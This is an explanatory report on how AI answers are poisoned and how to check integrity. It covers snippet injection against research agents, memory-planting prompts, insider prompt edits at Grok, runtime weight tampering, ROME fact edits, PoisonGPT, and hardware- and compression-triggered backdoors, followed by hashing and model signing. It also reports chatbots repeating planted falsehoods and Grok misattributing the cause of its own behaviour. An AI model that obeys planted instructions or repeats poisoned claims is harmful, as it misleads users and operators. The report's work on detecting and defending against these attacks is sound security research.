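The team intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one such page, so nothing false appeared on the real web. The added words promoted something that didn't exist. In one example, the team inserted a recommendation for "Sol Azteca", an invented Mexican restaurant, into a snippet from a Reddit forum about food in Austin. The agent's report listed the restaurant alongside real ones, called it "highly recommended", and cited the Reddit page.

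| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the planted words | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the invented thing | Share naming it when the search returned the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 38% to 51% comes from the last column. Over all runs, from about a fifth to more than a third of the reports named the invented thing, which is still a lot for one short comment.

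The simulation favored the attacker by putting the planted words into the snippet every time the page came up, whereas a real search engine chooses which words to show and might leave out a new comment. The team therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the very end, which is a bad position for an attacker. Between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the invented thing, though the team attacked three pages per topic in this test, so the agents had more chances to find a poisoned page. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports, and a current model might have repeated the planted claims less often.

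Some falsehoods were much easier to plant than others. When the search returned the planted words, STORM always recommended an invented roadside-assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. The team suspects that language models are less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. Each topic had only a few runs, so the exact percentages mean little.

The team did not attack commercial agents, because that would have required posting falsehoods on the live web, but it did count their citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be less exposed to planted falsehoods, although agents can also read pages that they don't cite.

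Some companies already seem to be trying this. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, a 404 Media article, reports that moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum said sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were secretly spamming it to influence chatbots. The Cornell team then ran another simulation, with 460 questions adapted from forums on supplements and similar substances, many of them unapproved as medicines in the US. One of the team's agents recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%).

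### Hoaxes that reached real chatbots

Public hoaxes have needed much less technique. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes in early 2026 writing an article for his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He made up a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI presented his ranking as fact when people asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

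Germain had chosen an easy target. Presumably no other page ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so any search on the subject would put his article at the top, with nothing to contradict it.

For some time, DuckDuckGo's search assistant told people who asked whether Donald Trump was dead that "Donald Trump died, June 7, 2026, from rabies". This error is more surprising, because Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world. The claim came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community that makes up stories for AI systems to repeat. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), the community started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. One post claimed that Trump had died on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance gave him rabies with a bite that was supposed to bring superpowers, and that Vance was now dead too, at the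 age of 205.

Ranking may explain why the AI relied on the joke rather than the news. Reporters write thousands of articles about what a living president does but few saying he is alive, so a post announcing his death matches the question better than most true articles do. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to the campaign and partly to the AI, which combined several sources badly. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, including small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4 nano, but Dellinger doesn't say which one wrote the answer.

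The summary also left out everything that showed the post was a joke. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the posts were clearly satire. The posts were satire, but DuckDuckGo's users saw a one-line answer that didn't make this clear.

Jokes can also mislead a system when nobody meant them to. Google's AI once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after its search found an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The joke was written before the AI model existed, so its author was almost certainly not trying to fool the model. By the definitions used here, this was a hallucination in an intact system, not poisoning.

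### False phone numbers and fake shops

Fraudsters use the same weakness to make money. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers described a campaign called "Dark Sourcery", in which scammers post false customer-service numbers for well-known companies. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that thousands of new posts appear every day on social media and on government and university websites. Someone who asks an AI system how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers real services for far more than the official price.

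The researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Chase. Globes gives no figure for how often chatbots passed on a false number. Removing the posts doesn't always help, because AI systems can still find copies on archive sites.

The researchers reported the problem to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its programme that rewards reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the findings, and noted that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. But this kind of failure is inconsistent because search results change and the model picks its words partly at random. One user may get a scammer's number, while an engineer who asks the same question an hour later gets the airline's.

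In November 2026, the firm Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand's products or what its regional websites were. It checked the answers for risky sites, meaning sites that impersonated real shops, took over the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

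Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, at 24%. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports 6,795 answers in total. If Podqi put the same number of questions to each chatbot, about 610 answers contained a risky site and about 350 of them recommended it.

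These rates probably overstate the risk for an average shopper. Questions about small brands or regional websites produced the most risky answers, and most people don't ask for something like the Norwegian website of a small shoe company. A small brand may have only one genuine site, and perhaps no regional one, so a fake competes with few genuine sites.

Not every fake shop is an attack on AI. Long before chatbots existed, scammers built such sites to catch people using search engines, and some of Podqi's cases may be old scam sites that a chatbot found. The shopper loses the same money either way. The scam-checking service Ask Silver had already found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *PSA*. Landymore describes some of these as clones of defunct brands' websites, made to steal bank details.

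### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

The most disputed case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers concluded that AI systems were the intended audience. They call this strategy "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the network's influence on ten leading chatbots in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who already assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. About a third of the 450 answers (151) repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles. News reports such as Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* have since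 cited NewsGuard's work as evidence that hostile states are manipulating chatbots.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute the problem more to these "data voids", where there is little good material to find, than to successful manipulation.

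Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions asked. NewsGuard asked only about false claims that it knew the network had pushed, and two-thirds of its questions were leading or malicious. Loaded questions tend to bring up more propaganda. In a separate test published in October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in about a tenth of their answers to neutral questions but about a quarter of their answers to malicious ones. The two Pravda studies also used different chatbots, and Alyukov's team asked far fewer distinct questions, so changing a few of them could have noticeably changed its result.

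NewsGuard's percentage is closer to the risk for someone who asks about a claim the network is promoting, perhaps after seeing it on social media. For someone who asks a neutral question about the war in Ukraine, Alyukov's is the closer estimate, though even his questions were about subjects of disinformation. Neither percentage measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter Russian disinformation.

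The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If no reliable outlet has written about a made-up story, the network's article will rank near the top without any special skill, just as Germain's did. Publishing millions of articles is a good way to have a page ready for each gap, whether or not the network's owners had chatbots in mind. But the data voids explain why the network has so little effect on well-covered subjects, where its articles compete with thousands of better ones. One possible remedy is for fact-checkers to publish accurate pages about obscure claims, so that searches have something else to find.

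At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim in NewsGuard's study did not link to the network's sites, so the network may not have been the direct source of every false answer. The chatbots may have read the claim on another site, learned it in training, read one of the network's pages without citing it, or agreed with a leading question. Neither study could look inside the chatbots to find out.

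### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

A poisoned web page affects only the answers for which the search returns it, but a false note saved from such a page to an assistant's long-term memory can affect answers on unrelated subjects for months.

Planting a false memory usually takes an instruction, not just a false statement. If a document tells the model to remember something, the model may save a note as if the user had asked for it. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024, using content such as shared documents and web pages. He got it to record that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. ChatGPT then used these notes in new conversations.

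Companies now use memory poisoning for advertising. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes web pages with a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

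Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's answers. It said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. The immediate harm is more likely to be biased advice than an outright falsehood, but biased advice about which health site to trust can lead someone to false information.

A memory shared by several users is riskier. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant misleading records there just by asking an agent questions. The agent later retrieves these records as examples of how to handle similar requests from other people. In one test with medical records, the planted records led the agent to look up the wrong patient and answer with that patient's real data, correctly copied.

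Planted notes are difficult for an engineer to diagnose from outside the account because the same question asked from a fresh account gets a normal answer, much as a model with a backdoor behaves normally without its trigger. The user can more easily find them, since many assistants let people read and delete their saved notes. But the user has to suspect the memory first, and a note that praises a company might look like a preference they once mentioned.

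### Whether citations protect the reader

Most AI search products list their sources, which in principle lets a reader catch a planted falsehood, but this protection depends on somebody opening the link. Anyone who opened the source for the hot-dog ranking would have found the winner's own website, and the post about Trump and rabies is obviously a joke to anyone who reads it.

Few people do. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source in the AI summary in 1% of their visits to search pages that had one. This doesn't mean that people check only 1% of the claims that matter to them, because many searches are trivial. Still, if even ten times as many readers opened the source of an important answer, and all of them noticed the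 problem, 90% would still go away with the falsehood. (Globes cites studies in which 92% of users accepted AI answers without checking, but doesn't name them.)

Unopened citations may lead people to trust a false answer that the sources don't support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with and without citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even randomly chosen ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

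Opening the link doesn't always reveal the problem either. In the Cornell team's restaurant example, the citation was accurate, because the Reddit page did recommend Sol Azteca. In a real attack, a reader who followed the link would find the recommendation in a genuine thread, among comments from people who had eaten in Austin. Nothing else in the report would alert the reader, because the poisoned reports were otherwise very similar to the clean ones. Likewise, a false phone number on a university's website appears at a respectable web address, and several planted posts with the same number would seem to confirm each other.

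Some planted sources can deceive careful readers for years. One editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022. If a chatbot had cited one of them, readers who checked the citation would have found a long, well-organised encyclopedia article.

A citation shows only where a claim came from, so a reader has to check the claim against a source the attacker could not have written. To check a support number, the reader can type in the airline's own web address or look at the back of the bank card. A map would probably be enough to check the invented restaurant.

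## Intruders and insiders who alter a running system

An intruder who has broken into an AI system, or an employee who already has a password, can directly change the system's instructions, its private documents or the model itself. Someone who only posts a false web page depends on a search engine to return it.

### What each kind of access can change

The system prompt is the easiest part to alter because it is ordinary text. Anyone who can edit it could add a sentence saying Apollo 11 landed in 1968, and the model would probably repeat the claim. But the prompt comes before every conversation, so the model may bring up the claim where it doesn't belong, or mention that it has instructions on the subject. An engineer who opens the prompt can also see the false sentence.

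An intruder in a private database can edit the passage that already ranks first and delete any that contradict it, without having to write a new passage that outranks the genuine ones. If someone changed a dose in a hospital's guideline, a chatbot that retrieves from it would give the wrong dose and correctly cite the hospital's document. Only people who asked about that drug would see the error.

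Many operators adapt a general model to their own needs with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the main ones. A common type replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 8, B and A together contain

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536,

or 0.4% as many. Someone who swaps the adapter can change the model's answers and leave the main file exactly as it was, so a check of that file alone would find nothing wrong.

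Changing the main weights takes more skill, and the result is much harder to read because the file contains only numbers. The last target is the runtime state, the working copy of all these things in a server's memory. If an intruder changes the prompt there, an engineer who opens the stored version still sees the correct text.

| Part | Access needed | Control over the falsehood | How an engineer could notice |
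|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit one text | High, but the claim may turn up in unrelated answers | By reading the prompt |
| Private database | Permission to edit documents | High, for questions on that subject | By comparing documents with a backup |
| Adapter | Permission to replace a small file | Moderate to high, with some skill | By checking the adapter as well as the main file |
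| Weights file | Permission to replace a large file, or a place in the supply chain | High for single facts, with side effects on related ones | By comparing the file with a trusted copy |
| Runtime state | Deep access to the server or to the program that runs the model | Depends on what the intruder changes | By inspecting memory while the system runs |

These ratings follow from how the parts work. Nobody seems to have compared all five in one experiment.

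### A model that passes inspection and changes afterwards

The most detailed public test of changes to the runtime state comes from Eclypsium, which sells security for hardware and firmware, the software built into devices. Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure* on 29 October 2026. CNN reported the findings the same day in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The chipmaker Nvidia took part in the work, which was meant to show how an attack on the underlying machines could affect a model without ordinary security tools detecting it, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

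The main idea is what the report calls an "integrity gap". Before a careful operator starts a model, software checks that the file of weights is the one the developer released. The server then copies the weights into its main memory and on into the memory of its graphics processors, and answers questions from those copies, often for days or weeks. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's warning that a component with enough privileges can alter the copies after the checks have finished. The stored file would still pass a repeat check because only the copies have changed.

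Security engineers have long known this problem in other software as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The risk grows with the time between the check and the use. That time is unusually long for a language model, since the operator may check it once and then use it for millions of answers.

Many components can reach a server's memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report's list, which includes firmware, memory controllers and management processors, and describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's story, Eclypsium's attack needed access to either the baseboard management controller or the data processing unit. The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer that lets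 administrators control a server remotely. The data processing unit handles network traffic and similar work, and an attacker who controls it can read and change the machine's memory. Both run their own software, so a security program on the main processor may not detect what they do.

The test ran on an Nvidia computing platform. In one scenario, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and made it give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report. The attack took less than a minute and users had no sign of it. (The minute presumably starts when the attacker already has access, which is the hard part.)

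A user would find it very hard to catch the Taiwan answer. If a chatbot puts the chance of an invasion at 30% when the unaltered model would have said 10%, the user can't look up the figure in a reference work and find that it is wrong. The advice about chest pain contradicts what any emergency service would say, so some users would recognise it as dangerous, though a frightened patient might not.

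Neither 何 nor Kalaycı names the models, gives the probabilities before and after the change, or says how often the altered models gave the intended answers. Those figures matter because unaltered models also sometimes give bad medical advice, and the wording of a question can shift a forecast. The two scenarios show that an attacker with the right access can steer a model's answers, but not how reliably or what else the changes damaged.

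The attack also requires the operator to have left certain protections off. 何 reports that, according to an Nvidia spokesperson, the industry already knew about such scenarios and strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium replied, in effect, that controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. Both statements can be true. A count of AI servers running with the protections off would settle how serious the danger is, but neither company seems to have published one.

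Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Eclypsium offers integrity checks for these components, and its product page, *ai infrastructure*, describes AI hardware as "blindly trusted to arrive secure". Nvidia sells the hardware and had just announced its own security platform. Eclypsium has also joined Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups, so the partnership was not an independent audit of either side. However, two outside hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

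An attack on memory affects only the copy of the model on the attacked machine, or on the group of machines that share that copy. If a service spread its requests evenly over 1,000 separate copies and an intruder altered one, about one answer in 1,000 would come from the altered copy, and a suspicious user who asked again would almost certainly get a normal answer. A large public chatbot is therefore a poor target for someone who wants to mislead everybody. A government department or bank that runs a model on a few of its own machines is a better target, which fits the report's warning that states could use such methods against particular users.

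A restart also removes the change, which helps users but destroys evidence. An engineer who restarts a server after a strange complaint may fix the problem and never learn that somebody caused it. If the intruder still controls the management processor, they can alter the newly loaded copy too.

Besides making false statements, an altered model could write insecure code. Geller quotes a passage in which the report warns that a subtle change could cause this, for example by weakening the code's check that a website is what it claims to be. A programmer would receive code that worked but had a security hole.

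### How an edit to the weights targets one fact

Unlike a random bit flip, a calculated change to the weights can target one particular fact, and the mathematics is surprisingly simple.

Suppose that one layer of a model received just two numbers. It gets (1, 0) when the text asks who was first on the Moon and (0, 1) when it asks who was first in space. The layer multiplies these by its two weights and adds up the results to get a score, and a positive score favours "Yuri Gagarin" while a negative one favours "Neil Armstrong". With weights of (−5, 5), the Moon question gives

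1 × (−5) + 0 × 5 = −5,

so the model correctly answers Armstrong. The space question gives 5, and the model correctly answers Gagarin.

Now add 10 to the first weight, which makes the weights (5, 5). The Moon question gives 5, and if these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Gagarin" is

1 / (1 + e^−5) ≈ 0.993.

The space question still gives 5, so that answer stays correct.

Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, but the principle is the same. If a layer with weights W receives the list of numbers k for the chosen subject, and the editor wants it to produce v, the smallest change that does so is

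ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The edit also shifts the layer's output for any other input x, in proportion to kᵀx, which measures how much x overlaps with k. In the small example, a question with an overlap of 0.1 shifts the score by 1, which would turn −5 into −4 without changing the answer. An overlap of 0.8 shifts the score by 8, from −5 to 3, so the model gets that question wrong too. The edit therefore tends to affect the answers to closely related questions.

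In 2022, Meng and colleagues published a refined version of this method, called rank-one model editing (ROME), which they developed to study where models store facts. It reduces the spillover by taking account of the inputs the layer usually receives. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, an early language model, the edited model gave the new false fact a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that they had not meant to change, the model gave the true fact the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

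In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a demonstration called PoisonGPT. The edited model named Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. The edit changed one matrix of about 67 million weights, or 1.1% of the model.

Mithril then ran the original and the edited model through ToxiGen, a standard test of whether a model recognises hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The small difference is not very surprising, since the test has nothing to do with the Moon. Still, a company choosing a model would very likely have looked at scores of this kind and seen no difference.

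The method can also be used to implant medical falsehoods, which is more worrying. In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Han and colleagues altered 1.1% of a model's weights to implant false biomedical facts, and checked the results on a set of 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the errors and did about as well as before on other medical tasks.

An attacker can also make this kind of edit in memory, without the hardware access that Eclypsium's attack needed. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test in which a malicious module in the Python code around a model used ROME to rewrite the weights in a graphics processor's memory and corrupt the answers. They explain that most security tools miss such changes because they monitor the main processor. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, whose product monitors graphics processors, and the test also showed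 that product detecting the attack.

These results probably overstate what an editor could do to a current chatbot. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and small, and neither could search the web. A current system might retrieve an article about Armstrong and answer from that instead of from its edited weights. An edited model may also give inconsistent answers, for instance by naming Gagarin as the first man on the Moon and Armstrong as the commander who stepped out first. Tian and Rizoiu's models were similarly inconsistent about the false capitals.

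### Tampered models that people download

Most people who run an open model get it from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. An attacker who uploads a tampered copy can reach many systems without breaking into any of them.

Mithril also tested this by uploading its edited model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. Hugging Face later disabled the copy. Because Mithril had announced what it had done, the upload is evidence that the repository would accept such a model, but not that people had been fooled.

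Most of the malicious models that security firms have since found in repositories carry hidden code rather than false facts. In 2024, the firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with hidden code that would run on the computer of anyone who loaded the models. Such code can steal passwords or let in an intruder, who could then change anything on the machine, including the model's answers. But a model altered only to give one false fact contains no hidden code, so a scanner that looks for code will pass it. For this reason, *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by the security firm Trend Micro, argues that defences have to examine how a model behaves as well as scan for code.

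Testing a model's behaviour can miss tampering that appears only under certain conditions. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that the security company CertiK demonstrated in November 2026. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, which is normally harmless. CertiK built a model in which these tiny differences switch on a backdoor, so the hardware triggers it rather than anything the user types. A buyer could test the model thoroughly on one type of processor and then run it on another where it behaves differently.

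The hidden behaviour in CertiK's demonstration was a tool call (an instruction from the model to other software) rather than a false statement, but the same trigger could presumably make a model state a falsehood. Researchers at ETH Zurich had already shown something close to this in 2024. They built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once a user compressed them to fit on a smaller computer. In one case, the compressed model worked the name of a fast-food chain into its answers.

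Someone can also tamper with a model after it is installed. In August 2026, Nvidia fixed a serious flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. Researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and change a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The change was persistent, so restarting would probably not have removed it.

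There seems to be no documented case in which someone secretly edited a model in a public repository to state a false fact and ordinary users believed it. This absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such an edit would be hard to find. Repositories contain a huge number of openly modified models, so a change to the weights is not suspicious in itself, and an investigator would have to guess which fact to ask the model about.

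### Access that nobody used to change answers

Some researchers have got into real systems and stopped before altering anything. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall reported that its AI agent had reached the main database behind Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey, in about two hours. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts, and CodeWall said it could have rewritten the prompts.

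The prompts matter more than the messages for false content. McKinsey's consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research and prepare advice for clients. An intruder could have used the prompts to make it favour one supplier or leave out a certain risk, and the result could have appeared in a client's report under a consultant's name. The intruder would not have had to change any software, so the usual review of new code would not have caught it.

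CodeWall did not change the prompts. McKinsey fixed the flaws within hours and said that an investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed clients' confidential information. That statement is about access to information and doesn't directly address whether anyone had edited a prompt earlier, though an edit might well have left traces. CodeWall sells security testing and had good reason to make the most of its discovery.

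To falsify a chatbot's answers, an intruder needs write access to its prompt, documents, memory or weights. Someone who can only read stored conversations has breached users' privacy but cannot change what the model says. Reports of intrusions often leave out this difference. Security researchers penetrated ChatGPT in September 2026, but that alone doesn't mean they could have changed its answers.

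In July 2025, an outsider added a prompt to Amazon's Q coding assistant that told it to delete users' files. Amazon distributed the altered version, but said the added code contained an error that kept it from running. The outsider could have used the same method to add an instruction to give false answers on any subject.

### An unauthorised prompt that reached the public

The clearest public case of falsified output is Grok's in May 2025. On 14 May, users of X found that Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Some replies treated the claim as true, and others called it disputed. No such genocide is taking place, and a South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary three months earlier.

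xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policies. The person had got around the company's normal review of prompt changes. xAI did not name them or explain their motive, and nothing in its account points to an intruder from outside, so this was probably an insider.

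It was the second such episode that year. In February, users had noticed an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. The edit removed evidence rather than adding a false claim, so Grok could summarise the remaining sources accurately and still mislead the user.

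Both explanations come from xAI, and nobody outside the company can confirm who approved what. This matters for deciding what kind of failure it was. If a manager had ordered the change in May, users would have read the same sentences, but xAI would have chosen the falsehood itself and the system would have kept its integrity. (The July 2025 update, by xAI's account, was an accident.)

Grok's explanations did not help establish the cause. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. Days later, after it had expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis murdered, Grok attributed that to the change of 14 May too. A chatbot can repeat an instruction in its prompt, but it has no record of who put it there or why. Its account of the cause may therefore be only a plausible guess.

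People noticed the May change within hours because the topic kept appearing where nobody had asked about it. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer users would have seen it, and most of them would have had no reason to suspect the prompt. The public record includes an altered prompt that was easy to see, but apparently no case in which someone altered a live public system's weights or memory to make it state falsehoods. Successful tampering of that sort would be the hardest to discover, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it is rare.

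After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts online, promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can look for odd instructions in the published prompts, but they cannot confirm that these match the ones Grok is running on.

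## Integrity checks on data, models and running systems

Confirming that Grok runs on its published prompts would require an integrity check. Such a check compares a file, a dataset or a calculation with a trusted record of what it should be. It can reveal changes, but a document that was already false when it was recorded will pass if it hasn't changed since.

### Hashes of training data

Most integrity checks start with a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Changing "1969" to "1968" in a long article gives a completely different value, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same value as the original.

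The publisher of a list of web addresses for training data can store a hash of each page or picture beside its address. A developer who downloads the item can then compute its hash and discard the item if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain and swap the pictures, and this check would defeat that attack.

Harmless edits also change the hash. About 175 million of LAION-400M's 400 million images had changed within months, so a strict check would have discarded 44% of the dataset, nearly all of it harmless as far as anyone knows. The attacker in Carlini's $60 example would have controlled 0.01% of it. The losses would probably be greater for web pages, because a new advert or comment changes the hash of the whole page even if the article is the same. Hashing only the article's text would avoid some of these losses.

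A hash check shows only whether data has changed since the hash was recorded. If a Wikipedia snapshot already contained a vandal's edit at that point, the check will accept the vandalised article and reject a corrected version.

Checking a large dataset also takes time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured the usual method, which computes hashes on a server's main processor. With small batches, the checks took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of small pictures, and 76% for a set of short texts. Their software, Sentry, computes the hashes on the graphics processor and cut these shares to 13% and 5%.

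Sentry uses a kind of hash that adds up. For two sets of items A and B with nothing in common,

H(A and B together) = H(A) + H(B).

This is useful because training programs shuffle data from many suppliers together, so no supplier's data arrives in one block. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it at the end with the total the supplier signed. A mismatch shows that something from that supplier has changed, although by then the training program may already have used the bad item. Also storing a separate hash for every item took 5% to 6.5% more space.

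### Signed models

A hash is no help if an attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't make a valid signature for an altered file.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for signing AI models, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher lists every file in the model's package with its hash, then signs the list. The files can include the weights, settings, vocabulary table and datasets. Publishers can sign with keys they already have or use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online identity so that nobody has to guard a long-term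 key.

Signing the whole package matters because an attacker can change any file the signature doesn't cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates that insert a user's question into the longer text the model reads. The attack in that paper uses these unsigned files, and signing and checking the complete package would stop it. An unsigned adapter creates a similar vulnerability.

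Adoption of model signing is still patchy. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. It also signs the models in its ready-to-run serving packages. In July 2026 Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said on the podcast *What's in the SOSS?* that Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, now signs models during upload and checks the signatures on its own servers (OpenSSF, 2026). But he said automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, two of the main programs for building and running models, had yet to come, and that tools such as Ollama could still add them. Dataset signing is also still only planned. Most people who download a model therefore probably get no check unless they run one themselves.

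A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't verify the training data, so a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned documents can still have a valid signature. The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT under its lookalike name, and the check would have passed for anyone who overlooked the one-letter difference.

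### Compressed copies of signed models

People who run open models on their own computers often use a compressed copy instead of the file the developer signed. Each weight in the copy has been rounded from 16 bits to about 4, usually by a third party. The third party can sign the copy too, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether it was made faithfully from the original.

The strongest integrity test for a compressed model is to repeat the compression and compare the two files bit by bit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. All 198 left out the compiler and its settings, which affect how the weights are rounded, and only 19 gave the version of the compression software.

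The copies may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the main 4-bit files from four repositories, but could not reproduce any from the published details alone. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each group of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that produced the same file on every machine they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could fix much of the problem with little loss of model quality.

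Without an exact match, the checker has to allow for harmless rounding differences between machines. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 12 million weights in a model the size of GPT-J, could go undetected among these differences. Their statistical test missed a targeted edit altogether.

Even an exact match would not expose a model like those from ETH Zurich, which misbehave only after compression. Nobody has tampered with the compression itself, so repeating it produces the same bad model.

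### Secure boot and remote attestation

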